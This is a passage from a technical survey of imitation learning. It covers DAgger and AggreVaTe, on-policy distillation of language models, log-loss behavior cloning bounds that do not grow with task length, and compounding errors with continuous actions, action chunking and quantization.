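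In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. Stages averaged about 4,250 units in length. The best version of DAgger halved β each round and covered an average of 3,030 units before Mario died, ran out of time or finished the stage. The version without mixing after the first round covered 2,980.

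Behavior cloning stopped improving early because Mario got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. Mixing helped slightly because an occasional action by the planner freed Mario and led to more varied states. Without it, many of the early examples showed him stuck in the same place. Too much mixing was worse. When β shrank by only a tenth per round, the policy was still improving when the experiment ended.

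In the handwriting task, a program read about 6,600 words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. A program that read each letter without using the previous one got 82% right. Training with the correct previous letter, the equivalent of behavior cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. The smaller gain makes sense because the previous guess was only a small part of the program's input, and a wrong letter doesn't prevent the program from reading later ones correctly.

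These results support the explanation of why cloning fails, since the missing recoveries are visible in the games, but they do not test the size of the theoretical bound. DAgger worked after 15 to 20 rounds, far fewer than the theorems require.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of each mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the demonstrator alike. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) makes this explicit by assigning a penalty of u to every wrong action and zero to the right one. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can go wrong with the example of a learner driving on a cliff road. If the demonstrator just goes straight once the car is over the edge, a policy that drives off the cliff at once can have a low error rate, because going straight is very easy to copy.

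Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), learns what each action costs. In each run, the current policy drives until a randomly chosen moment and then tries out some action. The demonstrator takes over until the end, and the reward from that moment on becomes the label for the action. A new policy then learns to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, using the data from all rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the loss relative to the demonstrator falls to at most

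H · ε_class

where ε_class is the average reward per decision that the best candidate policy gives up by not taking the best action, assuming that the demonstrator finishes the run. Suppose that this policy makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, of which nine cost 0.1 points and one costs 2. Then ε_class is 0.0029, and the limit for 100 steps is 0.29 points. The DAgger-style bound charges the full 2 points for every mistake and gives a limit of 2.

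However, each run yields a label for only one action, and someone has to measure or estimate the reward. The guarantee therefore covers only that reward, whereas the uHε bound applies to any reward for which u is small.

AggreVaTe can also fail when the demonstrator is much more skilled than any policy the learner could adopt. Ross and Bagnell imagine two roads, a short one between two cliffs and a long, safe one. The demonstrator handles the short road easily, so the labels favor the short road. The learner then chooses it even if every candidate policy would eventually fall off and some could have completed the long road.

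*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent algorithm, OVI, that queries only the demonstrator's actions and doesn't need to observe rewards. It looks for a policy that would do nearly as well as the demonstrator under every value function in a set of possible ones. Like forward training, it works through the task one step at a time. In simulated control tasks with ten rounds of queries, OVI outperformed DAgger, most clearly when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the demonstrator's. However, the number of queries needed for its theoretical guarantee grows with the fifth power of H.

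### The burden on a human demonstrator

These methods take up the demonstrator's time throughout training, and labeling the correct actions while the learner is in control is harder than demonstrating them. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) ran into this difficulty in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, where they used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly through a forest with one camera. From the second round on, the drone flew itself while a pilot labeled its flight by moving a joystick that had no effect on it.

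Without feedback, the pilot tended to turn too sharply, and the drone could learn to do the same. The researchers added a line to the video that showed where the current command would take the drone. The pilot also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected, so the researchers let the pilot label the video afterwards, played at a third of real speed.

DAgger also has to run bad policies in the real world before it can correct them. When it was used to train a drone, the pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent crashes, so the data excluded the most dangerous states. The guarantee then holds only if some learnable policy can stay within the region where the pilot lets the drone fly.

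After three rounds, the drone flew about 50 meters between failures in a park with few trees, while the pilot had flown more than 220 meters without one. In a dense wood, the drone managed about 40 meters and the pilot about 80. Compounding errors don't explain a good part of the shortfall. In the park, 29.3% of failures involved trees that the drone couldn't learn to avoid from labels because they were outside the camera's narrow view.

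Other versions of DAgger reduce the demonstrator's work. In HG-DAgger, a human supervisor takes control only when things go wrong, and the corrections become new training data. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger to find out why many robot policies do better when they carry out several actions before observing again. Compounding errors were a minor reason in their simulated furniture-assembly task. The demonstrators' reliance on memory of earlier events had a much larger effect, because the robot had no such memory.

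Queries are unnecessary if the demonstrator's runs include the states that the imitator's mistakes lead to. Suppose no state is more than C times as common in the imitator's runs as in the demonstrator's. The error rate on the imitator's states is then at most Cε, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* shows that the swap argument limits the loss of plain behavior cloning to uCHε. For C = 5 in the running example, this limit is 1 point instead of 10. If the imitator reaches states that the demonstrator never visits, C is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

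### On-policy distillation

A demonstrator that is itself a program can label any number of states. In distillation, a language model called the student learns to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The plain form, training on text that the teacher wrote, is behavior cloning, and each action is a token, a word or piece of a word. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, credits DAgger as an inspiration and describes the following loop:

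1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token, based on the text so far.
3. Each token receives the score log π_E(a|s) − log π̂(a|s), which is negative if the student found the token more probable than the teacher did.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with high scores more probable.

The total score, averaged over the student's answers, is −KL(P̂‖P_E), the negative of the KL divergence with the student's distribution first. Because total variation is symmetric, Pinsker's inequality also holds in this order, so the student's expected reward is within R · √(KL/2) of the teacher's. If the divergence over a whole answer is 0.02, their success rates differ by at most ten percentage points. But an average of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

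Thinking Machines Lab scores each token without regard to its effect on later text. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls such token-level methods myopic. One of the lab's examples shows a consequence that resembles the cliff problem. When asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, a student did the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases that began the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

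The method is efficient. The lab started with a student that solved 60% of the problems on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and raised that to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated that plain distillation would need 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score. The developers of the Qwen3 models reported 74.4% after 1,800 hours of processor time, against 67.6% after 17,920 hours of ordinary reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the developers of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were also using on-policy distillation, often to combine several specialized teachers in one student. Sriraman and colleagues give a theoretical reason for on-policy distillation's advantage when the teacher makes random errors.

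A stronger teacher does not always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same small student with two teachers. One was the same size as the student and had gone through further reinforcement learning, and the student made up more than 80% of the difference in scores. The other was larger and slightly better at mathematics, but the student did not improve. The overlap between the student's most probable tokens and the teacher's rose steadily with the first teacher but stagnated from the start with the larger one. In a similar experiment, on-policy distillation worked much better when they first trained the student on text written by its teacher. DAgger's first round, which uses only demonstrations, does the same job.

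A teacher model may have to judge situations that it would never have gotten into itself. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 0.02 higher. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. At the 15,000-token limit, the instability began at the ends of the answers and spread toward the beginning.

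## Log-loss training and guarantees that do not worsen with task length

In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that learning from recordings alone can often avoid a loss in performance that grows with the square of the task's length. For more than a decade after Ross and Bagnell's theorem, researchers had generally believed that only queries to the demonstrator could avoid this growth. Foster and colleagues analyzed behavior cloning trained with log loss, the form most engineers already use. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's, the bound on the loss in performance depends on the range R of the total reward, the number of candidates and the number of demonstrations, but not on the task length H.

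### The logarithmic loss

The behavior cloning described so far counts disagreements with the demonstrator. The logarithmic loss, or log loss, looks at probabilities instead. For each recorded action, it charges a policy the logarithm of one over the probability that the policy gave to that action. Training picks the candidate with the lowest total:

π̂ = argmin_{π∈Π} Σ_i Σ_h log[1/π(a_h|s_h)]

The outer sum is over the n recorded runs, and the inner sum is over the steps of each run. If the policy gives the driver's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that step is 0.11. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. Developers use this loss to train language models on text. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes it as standard for agents that learn to operate a computer's command line from a stronger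 model's runs.

Although the loss is a sum over single steps, minimizing it says something about whole runs. Because the probability of a trajectory is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

log P_π(τ) = Σ_h log π(a_h|s_h) + (terms for the world)

The environment's contribution to the probability of a run is the same for every candidate policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss is the one that makes the recorded runs, each taken as a whole, most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and its standard theory applies with each run counted as one sample, however many steps it has.

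### How close the trajectories get

The theory measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance:

D_H²(P, Q) = Σ_τ [√P(τ) − √Q(τ)]²

D_H² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Sriraman and colleagues include a factor of ½, so their maximum is 1. For the three-trajectory commute, where the total variation distance (TV) was 0.04, D_H² is about 0.0075. In general, TV² ≤ D_H² ≤ 2·TV. Unlike the KL divergence, D_H² stays finite when the imitator gives probability zero to something the demonstrator does.

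If Π is finite and contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy satisfies

D_H²(P̂, P_E) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n

The proof bounds the probability that a bad candidate policy has lower log-loss on the training runs than the demonstrator's own policy. For a candidate π at squared distance D² from the demonstrator, the ratio √(P_π(τ)/P_E(τ)) is above 1 when a recorded run τ is more probable under π than under the demonstrator. The expected value of this ratio over the demonstrator's runs is Σ_τ √(P_π(τ)·P_E(τ)) = 1 − D²/2. Because the n recorded runs are independent, the product of their ratios has expected value (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2).

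Training can select π only if that product is at least 1. A nonnegative quantity is at least 1 with probability no greater than its average, so training selects a given candidate with D² above 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability below δ/|Π|. Summing over all candidates, the probability that training selects any such candidate is below δ, regardless of the number of steps in a run.

### From trajectories to reward

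Foster and colleagues then prove that, for a deterministic demonstrator,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R · D_H²(P̂, P_E)

and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The proof counts whole trips on which the driver and the program disagree at least once. Suppose the driver makes a trip while the program records what it would do at every moment. Let ρ(π_E‖π̂) be the probability that the two differ at least once during the trip. As in the proof of Ross and Bagnell's theorem, only trips with a disagreement can lose reward, so the loss is at most R·ρ(π_E‖π̂).

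Now let the program drive while the driver takes notes, and call the probability of a disagreement ρ(π̂‖π_E). The two probabilities are equal. To see why, consider the chance that a particular trajectory occurs and that both choose its actions at every step:

P(s₁) · Π_h π_E(a_h|s_h) · π̂(a_h|s_h) · P(s_{h+1}|s_h, a_h)

This expression is the same whichever agent is driving, because the car carries out the same action either way while the two agree. Summing it over trajectories gives the probability of no disagreement, so that probability is also the same in both cases.

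Error rates per step lack this symmetry. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of a mistake at the first of 100 steps. When it is driving, the mistake puts the car in a ditch, where the program disagrees with the driver at every later step. Its error rate is 0.001 on the driver's trips and 0.1 on its own trips. The share of trips with at least one disagreement is 10% in both cases.

The last step connects ρ to the Hellinger distance. A deterministic driver never produces a trip that contains an action the driver would not take. If the program departs from the driver somewhere on a trajectory, then P_E(τ) = 0, and that trajectory contributes exactly P̂(τ) to D_H². All such trajectories together contribute ρ(π̂‖π_E), so ρ is at most D_H². (The published proof takes a less direct route and gets ρ ≤ 4·D_H², which is where the 4 in the theorem comes from.)

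The older analysis is looser because it uses Hε, the expected number of disagreements per run, to bound the chance of having any. For example, a program might drive perfectly except in fog, where it gets all 600 of a trip's decisions wrong. If one trip in 1,000 is foggy, its ε is 0.001 and its Hε is 0.6, but only 0.1% of its trips contain a mistake. A program that makes a single mistake on 60% of trips has the same ε and is much worse. But training would quickly rule it out, because a few recorded trips would almost certainly include a decision it gets wrong.

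### A worked example

Suppose the reward is 1 for an undamaged arrival, so R = 1, and training chooses among a million policies using 10,000 recorded trips. For δ = 0.01, log(2|Π|/δ) is about 19.1, and the bound is 8 × 19.1/10,000, or about 0.015. With 99% confidence, the program's success rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points below the driver's.

The older bound, R · H · log(|Π|/δ)/n, grows with the number of decisions even when its constant factor is left out:

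| Decisions per trip | Older per-step bound | Log-loss bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 (no guarantee) | 0.015 |

The number of candidate policies affects the bound much less than the number of demonstrations does. A set of policies a billion times larger would raise the bound only to about 0.032.

A neural network's weights have infinitely many possible settings, so |Π| can be infinite. In that case, Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate every candidate closely. Longer tasks require a finer approximation, but for simple families this adds only a logarithm of H. For example, if policies compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of d features, D_H² is at most of order d · log(Hn)/n, ignoring minor terms. A bound based on the number of weights guarantees nothing for a network with millions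 of weights and only 10,000 demonstrations. For large networks, the theorem is more useful for showing how the loss depends on H than for calculating the loss itself.

### Realizability and training error

The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi shows that without this assumption, the error of log-loss cloning can grow with H even with unlimited data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks with continuous actions where errors compound exponentially.

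Training must also come close to the lowest possible log loss. If the log loss per run ends up ε_opt above the minimum, the bound on lost reward rises by 8R·ε_opt. This term has no factor of H, but ε_opt is a sum over all the steps of a run. With R = 1, keeping the increase in the bound to at most 0.01 requires ε_opt to be at most 0.00125. On a task with 1,000 steps, that is about one millionth per step, so long tasks still require more precise training.

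Counting disagreements can achieve the same rate as log loss under ideal conditions. Suppose every candidate is deterministic and training finds one with no disagreements. That candidate matches every recorded run from start to finish, and Foster and colleagues show that its performance loss is of order R · log(|Π|/δ)/n. They consider this result fragile, because a leftover disagreement rate of ε_opt can add R·H·ε_opt to the performance loss. However, that rate is an average per step, while their ε_opt for log loss is a total per run, so much of the apparent difference comes from the units. A clearer advantage of log loss is that it also works for demonstrators who act partly at random.

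### Why the older lower bounds still hold

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that every learner can lose on the order of |S|H²/n points. The new theorem does not contradict this result, because |Π| can depend on H. In their tasks, the correct actions are unrelated from step to step, so the learner needs a separate rule for each step. With |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic rules for a single step and |A|^(|S|H) combinations of rules for a whole run, so log|Π| is H times as large as with one rule for all steps. For 52 states, two actions and 100 steps, it is about 3,604 instead of about 36.

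R contributes a second factor of H if the task gives up to one point at every step (dense rewards) rather than a fixed total (sparse rewards). The table omits constants, and |Π₁| is the number of candidate rules for a single step.

| | One rule for all steps | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards, R = 1 | log\|Π₁\|/n | H · log\|Π₁\|/n |
| Dense rewards, R = H | H · log\|Π₁\|/n | H² · log\|Π₁\|/n |

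Only the bottom right entry is quadratic, and it matches Rajaraman and colleagues' result. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) likewise attributes any dependence on H to dense rewards or to policies that change from step to step.

Using the same weights at every step is called parameter sharing, and Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all practical imitation learning does it. A driving program uses the same network throughout a trip, and a transformer, the usual kind of network in language models, applies the same weights at every position in a text. Sharing keeps log|Π| from growing automatically with H, but it may still grow if longer tasks require more complicated behavior.

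### What interaction can still add

With dense rewards and shared parameters, log-loss cloning falls short of the demonstrator by at most on the order of H · log|Π|/n. DAgger's bound of uH · log|Π|/n has the same order when the recoverability u is 1.

Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on the H/n rate for every set of policies. Their example has two states, and each run stays in the state where it starts. One state is rare, with probability 1/(56n). In that state, the demonstrator always takes the same action and earns a point per step for it, but the learner considers two actions equally likely to be the demonstrator's. The learner cannot choose where a run starts, and the chance that any of n runs starts in the rare state is below 2%. The learner therefore usually has to guess the action, and a wrong guess loses all H points whenever the rare state comes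 up. The expected loss is of order H/n, even though u is only 1. The same rate holds, up to a logarithmic factor, if only the runs in which the learner asks a question count toward n.

Interaction can help a great deal for some sets of policies, such as those with a separate rule for each step. For these, a version of DAgger that uses log loss has a bound of order u · log|Π|/n, up to a small logarithmic term, instead of R · log|Π|/n. With dense rewards, H = 100 and u = 2, the bound is about 50 times smaller.

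Another case is a demonstrator whose behavior is hard to learn but whose corrections are easy to learn. Suppose a task has two decisions, and half of the N possible first actions are good. The demonstrator picks one of the good ones at random. A bad first action leads to a state where one of two actions still earns the full reward, and the demonstrator knows which. This state never appears in the recordings, so a cloning method that picks from the candidate policies has to learn which first actions are good, which takes on the order of N demonstrations. A DAgger learner can pick its first action at random, reach the recovery state about half the time, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. After seven runs, the chance that it has not learned the answer is below 1%, however large N is.

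Viano and colleagues generalized this idea. A learner that can query the demonstrator only needs to be able to represent how much reward the demonstrator would earn after each action, which may be much simpler than the demonstrator's policy. They also prove that this ability is not enough when the learner has only recordings. Without further assumptions, the data required grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the set of possible demonstrators.

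DAgger can miss useful information. Foster and colleagues describe a task with a state that the demonstrator never visits, but where the demonstrator's answer would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that deliberately visits this state identifies the policy within a few runs, but DAgger never does because neither candidate policy leads there.

### Demonstrators who act partly at random

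People do not always do the same thing in the same situation, and a language model normally samples its words at random. Counting the runs in which the imitator and demonstrator disagree is useless for such demonstrators, because even a perfect imitator would score badly. For example, two copies of the same random driver would disagree on almost every trip.

The bound on D_H² still holds, however. Since TV² ≤ D_H², the loss for any demonstrator in Π is at most

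R · √(2·log(|Π|/δ)/n)

Like the bound for a deterministic demonstrator, this bound has no factor of H, but it shrinks more slowly with data. Reducing it to a tenth requires 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10 times as many. In the worked example, it is about 0.061 instead of 0.015.

Foster and colleagues refine this by measuring how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. Let V_E(s) be the reward the demonstrator expects from state s onward, and Q_E(s, a) the same expectation once it has chosen action a. The variance term is

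σ² = Σ_h E_{π_E}[(V_E(s_h) − Q_E(s_h, a_h))²]

A driver who chooses at random between two equally good lanes adds nothing to σ², while a driver who sometimes takes a road that is often blocked does. Up to constant factors, the loss is at most

√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · log(n) · log(|Π|/δ)/n

When the demonstrator is deterministic, σ² is zero and the bound matches the faster rate up to a factor of log(n). In general, σ² is at most the variance of the demonstrator's total reward, so it is at most R².

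With dense rewards, σ² can be on the order of H². The loss is then of order H · √(log|Π|/n), so keeping it below a fixed number of points takes on the order of H² demonstrations, even with parameter sharing. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than ũ in either direction, σ² is at most ũ²H, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with H. For H = 100 and ũ = 2, this bound is 400, whereas H² is 10,000. The condition is stricter than a limit on u, which covers only actions worse than the demonstrator's.

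The slower rate is unavoidable. In the simplest version of the lower bound, the demonstrator chooses once per run between two branches, taking the first with probability slightly above or slightly below ½. One branch gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none, but the learner doesn't know which. Observing n runs is like observing n tosses of a coin, so the learner can estimate the probability only to within about 1/√n. Always taking the more frequent branch isn't safe, because the reward may be on the other one. With probability at least 1/8, the learner falls short of the demonstrator by order H/√n points on one of these tasks. Querying the demonstrator doesn't help, because each answer is equivalent to another toss of the same coin.

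### Experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction that the performance gap between imitator and demonstrator does not depend on the task length H by training neural networks to imitate other networks. Each imitator started from random weights but had the same architecture as its demonstrator, which guarantees realizability. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged at most 1 at every task length.

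In Walker2d, a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the player shoots at enemies. The researchers made both demonstrators deterministic and varied H from 50 to 500. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss barely depended on H in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider as H grew. The researchers suspect that longer runs help because they contain more examples, which the theorem's worst case does not account for.

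In the language-generation task, by contrast, the loss increased with H when the number of demonstrations was fixed. A small transformer had to complete a sequence of three types of brackets, closing every open one in the right order, and earned a point if the whole sequence was valid. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the task, since longer sequences require a more complicated policy. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the demonstrator's weight matrices, and the logarithm of this product also grew with H. In a simple driving game, both the loss and the complexity measure rose only slightly. These results fit the theory but support it only indirectly, because the complexity measure is a stand-in for D_H².

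They estimated D_H² directly in Walker2d, using 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, and it predicted the imitator's reward well throughout training. Log loss on held-out demonstrations was also a good predictor. When they trained with squared error instead, the held-out error was a less reliable predictor, since policies with about the same error earned quite different rewards. But the imitators trained with squared error did about as well as those trained with log loss in Walker2d and the driving game, so these experiments do not show that log loss produces better policies.

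These results also do not explain away DAgger's success in practice. In the 2011 racing experiment, for example, the linear controller probably could not represent the human's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues note that studies favoring interactive methods typically do not isolate the effect of the loss function, and that the benefits of interaction may have causes other than task length.

Their results bear on a common worry that small errors inevitably build up when language models write long texts. Yann LeCun and others have speculated that this is a fundamental limit of predicting one token at a time. Foster and colleagues suspect instead that the errors come from the difficulty of making D_H² small, for example because of the data, the architecture or the optimizer. If a model earns one point for a correct answer, R is 1 and the bound does not explicitly depend on the answer's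 length. But D_H² covers the whole answer, and small differences at each token add up. If the squared distance is 0.0001 for every token, regardless of the text before it, D_H² reaches about 0.098 over 1,000 tokens. The bound then allows the success rates of model and demonstrator to differ by up to 31 percentage points.

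## Continuous actions and demonstrators the learner cannot represent

The guarantees so far treat an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different. This works for words and chess moves but not for steering angles or the torques in a robot's joints. If the driver turns the wheel by 3.12 degrees and the program by 3.13, the actions count as different. A program that is always off by a hundredth of a degree therefore has an error rate ε of 1, and the bounds H²ε and uHε guarantee nothing. Log-loss guarantees fail too, because two deterministic policies that never choose exactly the same action have the maximum squared Hellinger distance, 2.

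More data doesn't reduce how often the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* illustrates this with an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose output changes no faster than its input. After n exact observations, neighboring points are typically about 1/n apart, so a sensible guess between them is off by at most about 1/n. But the function can take infinitely many values within that range, and a learner has no chance of guessing the right one exactly. The average distance between the guess and the true value shrinks as n grows, but the rate of disagreement stays at 1.

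When actions are continuous, researchers measure error as the distance |π̂(s) − π_E(s)| between the learner's and the demonstrator's actions, averaged over the demonstrator's states. But if only one exact steering angle earned a reward, an error of a hundredth of a degree could lose as much reward as a crash. Theorems based on distance therefore assume that the reward changes gradually with the state and the action, which rules out a reward that drops abruptly at a cliff edge.

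### How small deviations grow

Suppose the program's first action puts the car a thousandth of a millimeter from where the driver would have put it, and this deviation doubles at every step. It reaches a millimeter after 10 steps, a meter after 20 and a kilometer after 30. Making the first action ten times as precise delays this growth by only about three steps. If the deviation instead halves at every step and each new action adds an error e, the total never exceeds 2e on a trip of any length.

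Control theorists call the second kind of system stable. To define this, compare two runs of the same system, with states s and s′ and actions a and a′. The system is exponentially stable if, for some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1,

|s_{t+1} − s′_{t+1}| ≤ Cρ^t · |s₁ − s′₁| + Σ_{k≤t} Cρ^(t−k) · |a_k − a′_k|

The effect of each difference shrinks by a factor of ρ per step, so errors of size e in every action have a total effect of at most Ce/(1−ρ).

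Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, who wrote *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in such a system. They make these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, smooth and stable, both on its own and under the demonstrator's control.
- The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth.
- The learner has n demonstrations and doesn't know how the system responds to actions.
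- The imitator looks only at the current state. Its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds is the same in every state.

They construct a family of tasks where a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to the order of ε_n, which shrinks as a power of n. Yet for every method that produces imitators of this kind, there is a task in the family on which the imitator's loss is at least of the order of

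min(1.05^H · ε_n, c)

where c depends only on how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 300. The result even covers learners that know the reward.

The core of the construction is a pair of possible worlds. In each, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action adds a_x to one and a_y to the other. For one choice of constants, the next state is:

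| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1.5x + 0.75y + a_x | −0.75x + a_y |
| World 2 | −0.875x + 0.75y + a_x | a_y |

Both worlds are stable if nobody acts. In world 1, x on its own would grow by half at every step, but it drives y in the opposite direction, and y pulls x back. The demonstrator cancels the 0.75y term in both worlds. It also cancels x by adding −1.5x in world 1 and 0.875x in world 2. But x is always zero in this part of the demonstrations, so the recordings from the two worlds are identical, and the learner can't tell from them how the demonstrator responds to x.

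A faithful learner also cancels the 0.75y term, which removes the pull that kept world 1 stable. If it responds to x by adding gx, each step multiplies x by 1.5 + g in world 1 and by g − 0.875 in world 2. These factors differ by 2.375, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, and x grows in at least one of the worlds. Even the best choice of g makes x grow by 19% per step in both. If the learner uses the demonstrator's response from the wrong world, x more than doubles each step. To start the growth, the construction adds a region where the demonstrator's actions follow an irregular curve. The learner can copy this curve only to within about ε_n, and its error there pushes x away from zero.

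In simulations of a similar task, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions did better than every learned policy. During one training run, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the imitator's performance got worse.

Less restricted imitators can escape this construction. Suppose x doubles at every step, and the imitator doesn't know whether its sign also flips. If the imitator alternates between adding 2x and −2x, one of its first two actions cancels x exactly, after x has at most quadrupled. An imitator with memory can infer whether the sign flips from the system's first response. Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of the time. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the success of diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise and can vary their randomness with the state.

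Better data can also limit the loss. If the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly in all directions and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, the loss of plain behavior cloning grows only linearly in H for a given training error. But if the system is unstable without control, has enough dimensions, and the demonstrations are narrow, every imitator's worst-case loss is at least of the order of min(2^H · ε_n, 1).

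### Predicting several actions at once

In action chunking, a policy predicts the next k actions from one observation and carries them out before the next observation. Most current robot policies work this way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking removes the exponential growth if the system is stable on its own. With long enough chunks, the imitator's deviation over a whole run is at most its training error times a constant that doesn't depend on H.

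Within a chunk, the actions no longer react to the deviation, so the system's stability shrinks it. The deviation can grow only at the start of a new chunk, when the policy observes the state again. In a simplified example, suppose the deviation shrinks by 20% per step and each new observation multiplies it by 5. Eight steps shrink it to 17% of its size, so even after the fivefold increase it is only about 84% as large as before. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the increase, so short chunks are enough. The policy must carry out the whole chunk, because if it predicts eight actions and uses only the first, it reacts at every step again.

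For systems that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues propose adding noise to the demonstrator's actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. The data then include recoveries from small deviations, without the repeated queries that DAgger needs. Some demonstrations must be collected without noise because it shifts the average path.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, assume less about the system. It need not shrink deviations, but the distance between two next states can be at most the distance between the current states plus the distance between the actions. Each policy's actions in two states also differ by no more than the states do. If the imitator is a distance D off course and reacts to its current state, its action can also be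 off by D, so the next deviation can reach 2D. Over H steps, the worst-case loss is of order 2^H · ε, where ε is now the average distance between the two policies' actions. With chunks of k actions, every action in a chunk depends on the deviation D at the start of the chunk and adds at most D. The deviation at the end of the chunk is therefore at most (k+1)D, and over H/k chunks the factor is (k+1)^(H/k) instead of 2^H.

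| Actions per chunk | Factor for H = 20 | Factor for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5 | 1,296 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 121 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 21 | 4,084,101 |

These factors assume that the imitator predicts every action in the chunk to within ε. This gets harder as chunks get longer, because later actions can depend on events the imitator has not yet observed when it predicts them.

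Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a delayed policy, which chooses each action from the state k steps earlier. Older states have had less time to drift off course. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks, policies that chose one action at a time without delay succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunking policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the figures in the same order were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so delay did not explain the whole benefit there. The researchers attribute the rest to averaging, since a chunking policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations. A policy that used a chunking policy's predictions with a random delay at every step succeeded in 71.8% of attempts.

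As in the furniture-assembly task, some of the benefit of carrying out several actions between observations comes from the demonstrators' memory. People often pause at a drawer handle before pulling, and a policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long it has already waited. Zeng and colleagues replaced such demonstrators with programs that needed no memory and found that carrying out one action at a time then worked about as well as carrying out longer sequences. Giving the imitator a long enough memory also removed the benefit.

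The stability assumption may also fit many robot tasks poorly. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a robot's actions in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether the errors grew. Clearly stable states were rare, and where the growth rate could be measured, the errors often grew. Chunking improves performance, but the theorem that removes the dependence on H may seldom apply.

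### Rounding actions into bins

Another remedy is quantization, which rounds each continuous action to the nearest of a finite set. Many robot policies built on language-model architectures do this. Two policies can then choose exactly the same action, and log-loss training works again. But the robot carries out the rounded action, which differs from the demonstrator's by up to ε_q, and more demonstrations do not reduce this error.

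*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* bounds the loss for a system that is exponentially stable under the demonstrator's control. It also requires that the probabilities of the rounded actions change gradually with the state. Up to constant factors, the loss is then at most

H · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H² · ε_q

For H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, the second term is 10 points, the same as the limit for behavior cloning with an error rate of 0.001.

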